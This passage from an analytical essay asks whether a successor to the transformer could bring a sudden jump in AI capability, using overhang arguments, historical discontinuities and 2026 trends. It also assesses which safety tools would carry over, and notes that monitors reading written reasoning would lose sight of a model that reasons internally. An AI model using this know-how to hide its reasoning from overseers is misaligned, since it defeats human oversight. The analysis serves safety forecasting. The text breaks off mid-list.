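Wightman and colleagues also measured how well a network performs when trained with a recipe tuned for another. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about as many parameters, and worked hard to find the best training recipe for each. Both recipes used the same number of passes through the data and the same number of images per step.

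| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network beats the other with its own recipe, so a researcher who tried only one recipe could pick either architecture as the better one, depending on the recipe. But the transformer's recipe, without any adjustment, raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.1 points from its old 76.1%, about four fifths of the 3.8 points it gained with its own recipe.

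Training recipes transferred less well to larger networks. The 600-pass recipe for ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of ViT-B, a vision transformer more than three times as large, from 81.8% to 80.4%. If language models behave similarly, a new architecture would immediately get most of the benefit of existing recipes, but using them could hide an advantage of a few percent. They would be unlikely to hide an advantage big enough to cause a jump in capability.

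A team building a new architecture would still have to find some settings from scratch, especially the step size. This takes fewer trials once the team knows how the best value changes with scale. For NFNets, the best step size fell slowly and steadily as models and training runs grew, and Smith and colleagues say two trials were then enough to find it. Instability is harder to prepare for. DeepSeek saw sudden spikes in loss in very large runs, and its fixes apply to its routers and SwiGLU layers. A different design could have other weak points that small experiments would not reveal.

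### Brumby-14B and the reuse of trained weights

A new architecture can sometimes inherit the parameters of an old model. In October 2025, Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, which it made by replacing the attention layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with recurrent layers that use a method called power retention, then training the model further.

Power retention is related to linear attention, which stores values in a fixed-size table and retrieves them less accurately when keys overlap. Power retention raises the dot product of a query and a key to a power, for example (q · k)². This square equals the dot product of two much longer vectors, one containing the products of all pairs of entries in q and the other containing the same products for k. With 128 entries there are 8,256 distinct pairs, so the table has far more room to keep keys apart, and its size still does not grow with the text.

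The additional training took 60 hours on 32 H100 chips and cost about $4,000. Manifest AI reported scores broadly comparable to Qwen3-14B's, better on some mathematics tests and worse on knowledge tests.

Brumby's low price was possible only because Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen3-14B, the model it was built from. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, Brumby's 1,920 chip hours come to about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations. Qwen3-14B has 14.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a thousand times as many. Training Brumby from scratch on as much text would have cost over $4 million at the same rate.

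The replacement also had to fit into the network where attention had been. Power retention uses queries, keys and values, so it could start from attention's existing weights for computing them. The feed-forward layers, which hold about four fifths of the parameters in each of Qwen3-14B's blocks, could stay in place. A network organized differently could not reuse these parameters.

Conversion can also weaken abilities that common tests don't measure, such as multi-hop reasoning in MiniMax's converted hybrids. Brumby is good evidence that a laboratory can try out a substitute for attention cheaply. But the converted model performed roughly as well as the transformer it came from, so it is weak evidence about whether a new architecture would bring a sudden jump in capability.

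Developers could also pass on what an old model has learned to a successor with any architecture that handles text. In distillation, the new model learns to reproduce the probabilities that the old one assigns to each token. The old model can write practice problems or grade answers too. These methods would help the successor catch up with the old model more than surpass it.

### Data, environments and tests

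Training data transfers almost completely to a new architecture. A token sequence is the same whichever network is trained on it, and nearly all the comparisons between transformers and recurrent networks used the same text for both. The proportions of code, mathematics and web pages might need adjusting, since Sun of MiniMax reports that architectures respond differently to data. An architecture that learned mainly from something other than text, such as acting in the physical world, would benefit much less from the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek collected for V4-Pro.

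Reinforcement-learning environments are tasks with an automatic check, such as a broken program together with tests that a correct repair must pass. The environment receives only text or commands from the model, so any architecture that can write them can use it. A recurrent design might benefit more than a transformer, because its constant-size memory means long attempts need less compute. The transformer's parallel processing does not speed up writing attempts, so this advantage matters less as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training.

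Evaluation suites, the collections of tests that developers use to compare models, transfer just as easily, but they may be misleading. Developers chose today's tests while working on transformers, and a new design can fail in ways that the tests miss, as MiniMax's hybrid did. Tests can also make a design look worse than it is, as MMLU's lettered options did with Mamba-2. Such results could lead a team in a hurry to drop a good design or scale up a bad one.

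### Software written for attention

Almost any new architecture could use the existing software that spreads training over thousands of chips, recovers from failures and multiplies matrices. But routines that make attention fast, such as FlashAttention, would be useless to a network without attention, and a new operation might run several times slower than it could until someone writes an equally good routine for it.

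The same is true of the programs that serve models to users. They took about a year to support hybrids properly, even though hybrids resemble transformers in most respects. Supporting a more unusual design could take longer, though coding agents may shorten the work. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of such agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. If agents can write fast routines for unfamiliar operations, one of the transformer's main advantages will shrink.

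### General and transformer-specific tuning

A new architecture would inherit some of the gains from nine years of tuning transformers. Better data, optimizers and ways of dividing compute between model size and training text improve almost any network. Improvements to attention help only models that use it, so they put a rival without attention at a disadvantage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tuning has made the transformer 20 times as efficient as it was in 2017, and that a new design is inherently 3 times as efficient as an untuned transformer. The table shows how the new design would perform on its first day if most of the tuning were general, and if most were specific to transformers.

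| | Mostly general | Mostly specific |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from general tuning | 10 | 2 |
| Gain from tuning specific to transformers | 2 | 10 |
| Efficiency of the tuned transformer | 20 | 20 |
| Efficiency of the new design | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

If most of the tuning is general, the new design is immediately better by a factor of 1.5. If most is specific to the transformer, the new design looks more than three times worse, even though it would be better if engineers could tune it equally well. A new design can therefore compete more easily when more of the tuning is general, because engineers don't have to repeat that work.

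If a new design replaces only attention, much of the tuning done for transformers seems to carry over. The Adam optimizer and the Chinchilla proportions do not depend on attention, and neither do SwiGLU and mixtures of experts, which belong to the feed-forward layer. But rotary position encoding, latent attention and DeepSeek's indexer are of no use without queries and keys. The gains from these attention-specific techniques are large for long texts, where recurrent designs used to have their biggest advantage. A rival must now beat sparse attention with a compressed cache, which is harder than beating the attention of 2020.

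This makes the overhang argument weaker for radical designs. Hybrids and converted models like Brumby could reuse nearly everything built for transformers, but so far they have brought useful savings and no jump in capability. A network without layers, or one that did not learn by backpropagation, might offer more, but it could not use many of the existing recipes and routines, and perhaps would not have suitable chips. Alexander's point about having already scaled up is strongest for a design that looks much like a transformer from the outside but learns much more from the same computation. No published design has shown a large gain of this kind.

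### Which safety tools would carry over

Developers have also built tools for checking and controlling models. Behavioral tests, output filters and sandboxes that restrict a model's actions would mostly carry over to a new architecture, because they work with inputs and outputs. Tools for examining a network's internals would need more work. Some find recognizable features in the vectors that pass between layers, and researchers could retrain these tools for any network with similar vectors. Others trace which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, so they would not work on a network without attention heads.

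The biggest loss in moving to a new architecture could be written reasoning. A transformer's number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take before it writes a token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through text. People or other models can check this text for signs of cheating or deception. The text is an incomplete record of what the model computes and can mislead, but it often reveals a plan before the model acts on it.

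An architecture that fed its internal vectors back through its own layers could reason for many steps without writing anything, so a monitor that reads text would have nothing to check until the answer appeared. Dragon Hatchling's puzzle model already refines its drafts this way. Hybrids like Kimi K3 pose less of a problem because their recurrent layers mostly make simple updates to a memory. This adds little room for long hidden reasoning, so they still have to write out most of a difficult solution.

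## How suddenly the gain would arrive

A better architecture would cause a jump only if most of its gain reached leading models within a short time. The same gain spread over five years could look like ordinary progress. How suddenly the gain arrived would depend on how quickly a laboratory could get from a first test to a full-sized model, and on how good the early versions were.

### Measuring a jump in years

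The size of a jump is the number of years of ordinary progress that arrive ahead of schedule. This measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in the history of technology that its researchers kept extending until 2020. For each technology, they estimated how fast a record had been improving and compared every new record with the one before:

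jump = (new record − last record) / progress per year − years since the last record

In their example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the record is 95 years ahead of the trend.

AI efficiency grows by a factor each year rather than by a fixed amount, so the calculation needs logarithms. If algorithms normally become r times as efficient every year, a compute-equivalent gain of G is worth

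years gained = ln G / ln r

Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement between 2014 and 2023 implies that r is about 3. Progress has probably sped up since then, so the table also includes r = 6. The gains of 16 and 100 come from the earlier example of a design with a 20% larger exponent. In the last two columns, ordinary progress also includes growth in training compute, assumed to be 2.5-fold a year.

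| Gain | Algorithms 3× a year | Algorithms 6× a year | 3×, with compute growth | 6×, with compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

The faster the field is already moving, the fewer years a given gain is worth.

The size of the jump is each of these figures minus the time the gain takes to arrive. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year, and a laboratory releases its next model a year after its last, with a 100-fold gain from a new architecture and no other improvements. That is 4.2 years of normal algorithmic progress in one year, a jump of 3.2 years. If the gain instead arrived in four yearly steps of about 3.2 times each, there would be almost no jump.

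AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. If AI improves threefold a year, a ten-year jump would require a 59,000-fold gain, and at sixfold a year, a 60-million-fold gain. No estimate of the transformer's gain comes near either figure. But ten years is too high a bar for a field that moves this fast. GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3, and a sudden jump as large as the one between them would matter a great deal to anyone preparing for the next model.

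### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives, and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Many were in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that was also a clear break from the earlier trend, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. On average, these large jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

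*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that several of the ten events involved a threshold. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete for the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so 16 years of gradual improvement appeared in the record at once. The same could happen with AI on any task that requires a long series of steps to go right. A model's reliability at each step might rise smoothly while its success at the whole task went from rare to common within a year.

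Nuclear weapons, by contrast, brought a sudden jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion to build them. A new AI architecture would also have heavy investment, but none of the known rivals to the transformer relies on a discovery comparable to a new source of energy.

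Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six tracked how well a product did its main job, and had two jumps in total, neither longer than a century. A single feature can improve suddenly when designers sacrifice everything else for it. The German army's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. A specialized AI model can likewise set a record on one benchmark without being much use for anything else.

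Two of the trends concerned AI: errors in the ImageNet contest and the ratings of chess programs. Neither had a jump of more than ten years. Grace describes AlexNet, the convolutional network that won ImageNet in 2012, as only a few years ahead of a very short trend. But according to the table above, a 100-fold gain would also bring a jump of about a few years. This makes AlexNet a fair precedent for a modest jump from a change of architecture, although the contest had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

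A jump can also be the start of faster progress. In 15 of the 38 trends the pace changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, after the discovery of a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, the yearly rise in the record temperature went from 0.41 degrees to 5.7. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

### Heninger's search for overhangs

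The argument for a jump relies on an overhang. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, was interested in what would follow a temporary ban on AI development, so he looked for examples of overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, 2023). He looked for a steady trend, then a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then rapid growth back to the old trend as engineers used inputs that had kept improving during the pause.

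The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and progress stayed slow until 1963. The war had produced the jet engine, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, and speeds rose quickly for two years, though they did not quite reach the old trend. Even this case is weak, because so few people were trying to break the record. In a more valuable field, someone would probably have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

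Heninger concludes that overhangs of this kind are rare and suggests several reasons. Temporary bans tend to become permanent, investors and talented people leave a field that governments have halted, and demand for its inputs falls. None of these reasons applies to a new architecture, because there has been no pause, investors are spending heavily, and the transformer creates demand for chips. Heninger's search is therefore weak evidence against a sudden jump from a successor to the transformer.

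Optical cables, a case that Heninger set aside, are more relevant. Their capacity rose steadily through several generations, stalled before the fourth, and then rose very fast. The stall came from the technology itself, because the fourth generation needed three changes at once while most earlier ones had needed only one. The case was therefore useless for predicting the effects of a ban, but it resembles a field waiting for a better design. The fast rise returned capacity to the old trend but not above it. That long-run trend was itself a series of such generations, just as AI's threefold yearly rate already includes the gain from the transformer.

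### Branwen and Christiano on a world without transformers

In late 2021 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on the scaling of neural networks, argued online with Paul Christiano about whether the transformer had been a jump. Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI progress to be fairly gradual, had dismissed the transformer as an example of one because its measured effect was not that big. But he would have been surprised by an invention that made the difference between a method that did not scale and one that did.

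Branwen replied that the transformer was exactly such an invention. Hardly anyone had built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, because larger ones stopped improving. Branwen cited Kaplan and colleagues' curves and the exponents Droppo and Elibol measured in speech. GPT-3 used about 36,000 times as much compute as the largest speech models in that study. Over that range, the difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage grow a little more than sixfold. Branwen considered this a minimum, because the speech models were already close to the lowest possible loss, which left little room for a difference to appear.

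Branwen then described a world in which nobody had invented the transformer. OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen it fail, and stopped. Other companies would not have built the large models that followed GPT-3. Researchers would have concluded that recurrent networks had matured, and would have kept using small ones while chips improved. The longer this lasted, the more unused compute would have been available to whoever finally invented the transformer. Branwen thought the real world already showed this, because no improved recurrent network had emerged to keep the trend going.

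Christiano answered that observing the actual world doesn't show what would have happened in Branwen's. That depends on what researchers would have done instead, and by 2017 many of them already used attention together with LSTMs. He asked whether attention never caught on in Branwen's world, or whether everyone used it without thinking of self-attention. He might have agreed with Branwen about the consequences in either case, but he considered such worlds implausible and preferred to judge the transformer by its actual effect.

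Christiano's argument is stronger here. Someone would probably have found a design similar to the transformer within a year or two, given Parikh's earlier attention model and the strong convolutional translation systems of 2017.

Branwen was right that delay makes a scale-dependent gain larger. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, waiting from 2017 to 2023 would have multiplied the gain by 4.6. At threefold yearly progress, that adds about 1.4 years' worth of progress to the jump. The effect is moderate, and this may be an overestimate, since companies would have bought fewer chips without transformers to train.

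### Christiano's condition and the compute of 2026

Christiano also described what would lead to a hard takeoff, a rise to far more powerful AI too fast for anyone to respond. Existing methods would have to stall at around 10²⁵ operations while AI research used 10³⁰, and the new method would have to be more than ten times as efficient. Christiano did not think the transformer had met this condition, and expected progress to get smoother as the field grew.

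The field of 2026 does not meet it either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations to train, and the largest recent runs took around ten times as many, with no published sign of a stall. Nobody does research at 10³⁰ operations. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have performed about 2 × 10²⁹ useful operations in a year, so 10³⁰ would have taken them five years. If the stock has grown 2.5-fold since then, it would still take about two years. No known rival has come close to a tenfold gain over a modern transformer.

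A smaller gap does exist. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, 200 times as many as a training run of 10²⁶. A method that kept improving where transformers stalled could in principle use some of that extra capacity immediately. But Christiano's condition requires a 100,000-fold gap, and OpenAI already uses the extra capacity for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

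Christiano mentioned another route to a hard takeoff, in which AI research used only a small part of the world's compute until a modest invention set off a very fast increase. That was possible in 2017, when the training compute of the largest transformers was about to grow 14,000-fold in three years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about a tenth of the world's running AI chips, so even a tenfold increase would have required nearly all of them. Christiano had expected most of the feasible growth to be over before the critical period.

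A hard takeoff is much more extreme than a jump of two or three years, though. The smaller jump requires only a large gain that moves quickly from the first test to a leading model. It could happen even if progress on the transformer hasn't stalled and there is no vast store of unused chips.

### From a small test to a leading model

A new architecture usually goes through a small test, a series of larger tests, a full training run and a release. The table shows the invented design with the 20% larger exponent at each stage. It assumes 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip and an exponent of 0.05 for the old design's reducible loss.

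| Training compute | H100s | Running time | Gain | Reduction in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 8 | 5 minutes | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| 10²⁰ | 100 | 42 minutes | 6 | 9% |
| 10²² | 1,000 | 7 hours | 16 | 13% |
| 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 3 days | 40 | 17% |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 29 days | 100 | 21% |

In the smallest test, the design that will eventually be 100 times as efficient looks only 2.5 times as efficient. Its loss is 4.5% lower, which a researcher might attribute to better training settings. A laboratory could easily drop the idea, which would make a later jump larger.

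Fitting a curve to several small tests helps, but the prediction is still rough. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that an error of 1% in the reducible loss corresponds to an error of 22% in compute. Suppose a team measures the gain at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations and makes errors of 1% in opposite directions. If it used the measured slope to extrapolate from the true gain of 4 at 10¹⁹, it would predict a gain at 10²⁶ of anywhere from about 25 to 400. The team would know that the design was promising but not whether it was worth one year of progress or five.

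Larger tests of a new design make the gain more gradual. Each one gives the laboratory a better idea of what to expect, and a team can add the useful part of the design to its existing models before the rest is ready, as Qwen's engineers did with recurrent layers. Publication makes the gain more gradual still, because competitors start to adopt the idea while it is immature. Secrecy makes the gain more sudden for outsiders, because they see only the end of the process.

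All the tests before the full run would take less than four days of running time in the table, so the chips themselves would not cause much delay. In practice, a team needs many runs at each size to find good settings, and some problems appear only late, as MiniMax discovered with its hybrid. Debugging would more realistically take weeks or months.

A jump is most likely to occur at the full training run, because companies train their largest models only occasionally. In the example, the new design would match a 10²⁶-operation transformer with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Going straight from that size to a full run would multiply effective compute by 100. If the laboratory first released a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that model would have about 6 times the effective compute of the old one, and the full-sized model would have 16 times more again. If effective compute normally triples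 each year, the intermediate release would split a jump of 4.2 years' progress into jumps of 1.7 and 2.5 years. A company under pressure from competitors would probably release the intermediate model, since it would already be the best available.

How a company releases a model can make the gain look more gradual or hide it. After pretraining, a new model still needs further training, safety tests and software to serve it efficiently. The company can use the model internally during that time, so its researchers may notice the effect months before customers do. The change could then look more sudden to the public than it was.

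The transformer took three years to go from translation to GPT-3. Hybrids took only ten months to go from Qwen3-Next to Moonshot's flagship Kimi K3, but they keep most of the transformer and save compute more than they add ability. A reasonable guess is that another design resembling the transformer would take about a year. At that pace, a 100-fold gain could cause a jump equal to a few years of progress, but a 16-fold gain would mostly blend into the trend.

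### Byrnes's argument for a much larger jump

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects something far more sudden. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that a small group will go from an obscure research project to superintelligence in two years at most. The change would go beyond architecture, because the new system would also learn in a different way from language models. The argument runs as follows:

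1. The human cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, and its design has to fit into a small genome. That one design invented farming, science and computers, so a simple and very powerful way of learning must exist.
2. Language models lack it and will not reach superintelligence, however much compute they get.
3. The new method will need very little compute, perhaps a thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022.
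4. It will attract little attention until it can do things that language models can't, and most of the research will be finished by then.
5. Getting from that point to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. A single training run might cover the whole distance.

The fourth step makes the jump so sharp. Language models became useful early because imitating human text is an easy way to acquire a great deal of human knowledge. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to resemble AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero started from random moves, and the same process that brought it to the level of a good human player then took it far beyond that level. A brain-like system would likewise look unimpressive for most of its development and then pass through the human range quickly.

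In the third step, the overhang would matter for running the system rather than training it. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², which ten H100s could perform in about two months, so developers with a new method that needed so little would not have to wait for a company to free up a data center. Byrnes thinks the millions of chips already installed could run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

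Byrnes calls the compute figure a guess, based on opinions about what the brain computes, and no experiment supports it. One reply under *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human lifetime of brain computation takes roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 at the time. Many groups can therefore already afford experiments at that scale. This makes a sudden discovery by a small group more plausible, but it also means a shortage of compute can't explain why nobody has made one yet.

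A long reply under Byrnes's essay disputes the last two steps. It argues that a weak version of the new method would come first and that developers would combine it with language models, so its benefits would become part of the existing trend. The reply also argues that more than a year before the method could run on one graphics card, someone would use a large cluster to make an inefficient version do valuable work, including AI research. Even a simple idea can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but reaching today's models took many years of research.

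The reply also disputes the lesson drawn from AlphaZero. Go and chess programs took many years to progress through the range of human ability, partly by using human games and rules of thumb. Even AlphaZero may have needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled play to play far above the best humans. The writer expects more general AI to improve more slowly around the level of top human experts, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement would require about a 40,000-fold increase in compute.

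Byrnes answers that the transition would be slow only if some bottleneck let a system do impressive work but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort. Byrnes cannot think of one, and expects the 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain to supply any missing tricks. The reply is that efficiency may be the bottleneck, because early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain and closing that gap would take time.

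The reply is more convincing on this point, because it describes what has happened with neural networks so far. But it assumes that the early versions are good enough for someone to run them on a large cluster. If a method produces almost no results until several parts are in place, as with the fourth generation of optical cables, nobody will pay to scale it up early. Byrnes's scenario is possible for such a method, though there is no sign that one is close.

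Byrnes states the second step as a belief without defending it in the essay, and expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. Language models have kept improving since 2025, so a new method now has to outperform much stronger models before it attracts attention.

### Why first versions are usually poor

New technologies often begin as promising ideas that work badly. Engineers improve them in the laboratory, and companies adopt them once they are slightly better than what they replace, so performance rises smoothly even though the design has changed completely. Neural machine translation, for example, worked very differently from the hand-built systems before it, but about two years passed between the first recurrent translation models of 2014 and Google's adoption of GNMT.

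The transformer is a partial exception, since its first published version already held the record in translation. But its components had gone through their weak early stage in other models.

Most small demonstrations also lead to nothing. In 2025 a design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model attracted attention for solving ARC-AGI puzzles with only 27 million parameters. One forecaster gave a 75% chance that, within six months, a model from that line of research would match GPT-4 in language with at most a tenth of its parameters. A prediction market on a similar question stood at about 10%. ARC Prize then found that an ordinary transformer did about as well as the new network in the same setup, and the forecaster became less confident.

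Poor first versions of a new architecture give some warning, but only to people who know which ones to watch. They also do less to keep progress gradual than they used to, because a laboratory can now go from a weak prototype to a large model in months. In 2017 the field had to build the chips and data sets as it scaled up.

### Published probabilities

Few people have estimated the probability of a sudden rise, and most of the estimates include causes other than architecture. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano repeated an earlier estimate of about 30% for a fast takeoff, defined in economic terms as world output doubling within one year before it has ever doubled within four. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the AI Impacts study, gave about 70% for a fast takeoff in the everyday sense and 85% under the economic definition. Both figures include takeoffs in which AI speeds up its own development,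 so they overstate the chance of a jump from a new architecture alone.

A later estimate by a participant in the same debates addresses the question more directly. The participant put about 10% on a large algorithmic breakthrough taking AI from well below a very powerful level to that level within about a month. They put about 40% on a milder possibility, that very powerful AI will arrive while a method less than a year old is temporarily making progress substantially faster, but they were quite uncertain about this second figure. Both numbers are judgments rather than calculations, and "algorithmic breakthrough" covers new training methods as well as new architectures.

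## Rapid gains made without a known change of architecture

Leading laboratories have sped up their progress several times since 2024 without announcing a new architecture. The first acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In late 2025 Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast as before, and in 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall steeply after almost three years of little change. If the transformer can still produce sudden gains, a long period without a new design is weaker evidence of how much potential has built up for a successor.

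### Reinforcement learning on written reasoning

Since a transformer can take only a limited number of steps per token, it has to write out the intermediate steps of a long argument. GPT-4 could already use such steps productively in 2023, according to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the skill, roughly as follows:

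1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, and writes several attempts, each with a long stretch of reasoning before the answer.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. In DeepSeek's version it also divides by the standard deviation.
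4. It then changes the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. Habits such as checking a step or starting again become more common because attempts that contain them tend to succeed more often.

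This stage starts from an ordinary pretrained model and changes only its parameters, so it needs no new architecture. It also leaves pretraining loss alone, which makes its effect easy to separate from that of better pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, made this comparison in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set the losses of several models beside their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

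| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) likewise rose from 130 to 133 to 140 with hardly any difference in loss.

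Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, slightly more than the sevenfold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the transformer. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of algorithmic progress. At sixfold a year, it equals 1.3 years. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the model. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before a short answer, so part of the gain comes from using more compute on every question.

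### Epoch AI's tests for an acceleration

A single tenfold gain would lift capability once and then leave the old trend in place. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models did more than that. The researchers used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150
- the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
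- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for machine-learning tasks.

Questions differ in difficulty, so the mathematics index estimates an ability θ for each model from the formula

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. This puts models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

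The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from one straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, compared its predictions for the next six months with the actual scores, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

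WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, an unusual setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

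If the first explanation is right, reasoning training improved a narrower range of tasks than a better architecture might. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. An architecture that lowered pretraining loss would probably help with more kinds of tasks. The researchers also can't attribute the whole acceleration to one method, because laboratories began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months.

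The faster trend continued after the first reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed over that period.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, meaning the models before any reinforcement learning, on OpenAI code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%.

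The loss then stayed almost level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 was an exception, but OpenAI didn't build on it directly with a larger model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article in the publication Transformer, reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

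Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one with a loss of about 0.76 (a typical probability of 47%) began to produce groundbreaking results. That model was probably GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the published losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, whose loss is lower still.

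But the factor of seven depends heavily on the plateau. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. The 2026 rate is at most about twice that. Even a return to the earlier rate would have been unexpected, because under a scaling law each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the yearly fall in loss should shrink.

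Lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 30 times as much compute under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, which they fitted without an irreducible loss. It would take about 100 times as much if the irreducible loss were 0.5 (an invented figure) and the reducible part fell with Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093. Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, and both exponents come from web text, so these estimates are only good to an order of magnitude. But they are in the range of gains that forecasters hope for from a new architecture, and most of the fall came within a year.

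### Possible causes of the 2026 acceleration

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the architecture changed. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. "Long-term research" could include a new kind of layer, a better optimizer or better data. Pachocki adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models, but doesn't describe those contributions. The acceleration therefore happened without a known change of architecture, though one may have occurred.

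gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that needs no new architecture:

1. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years.
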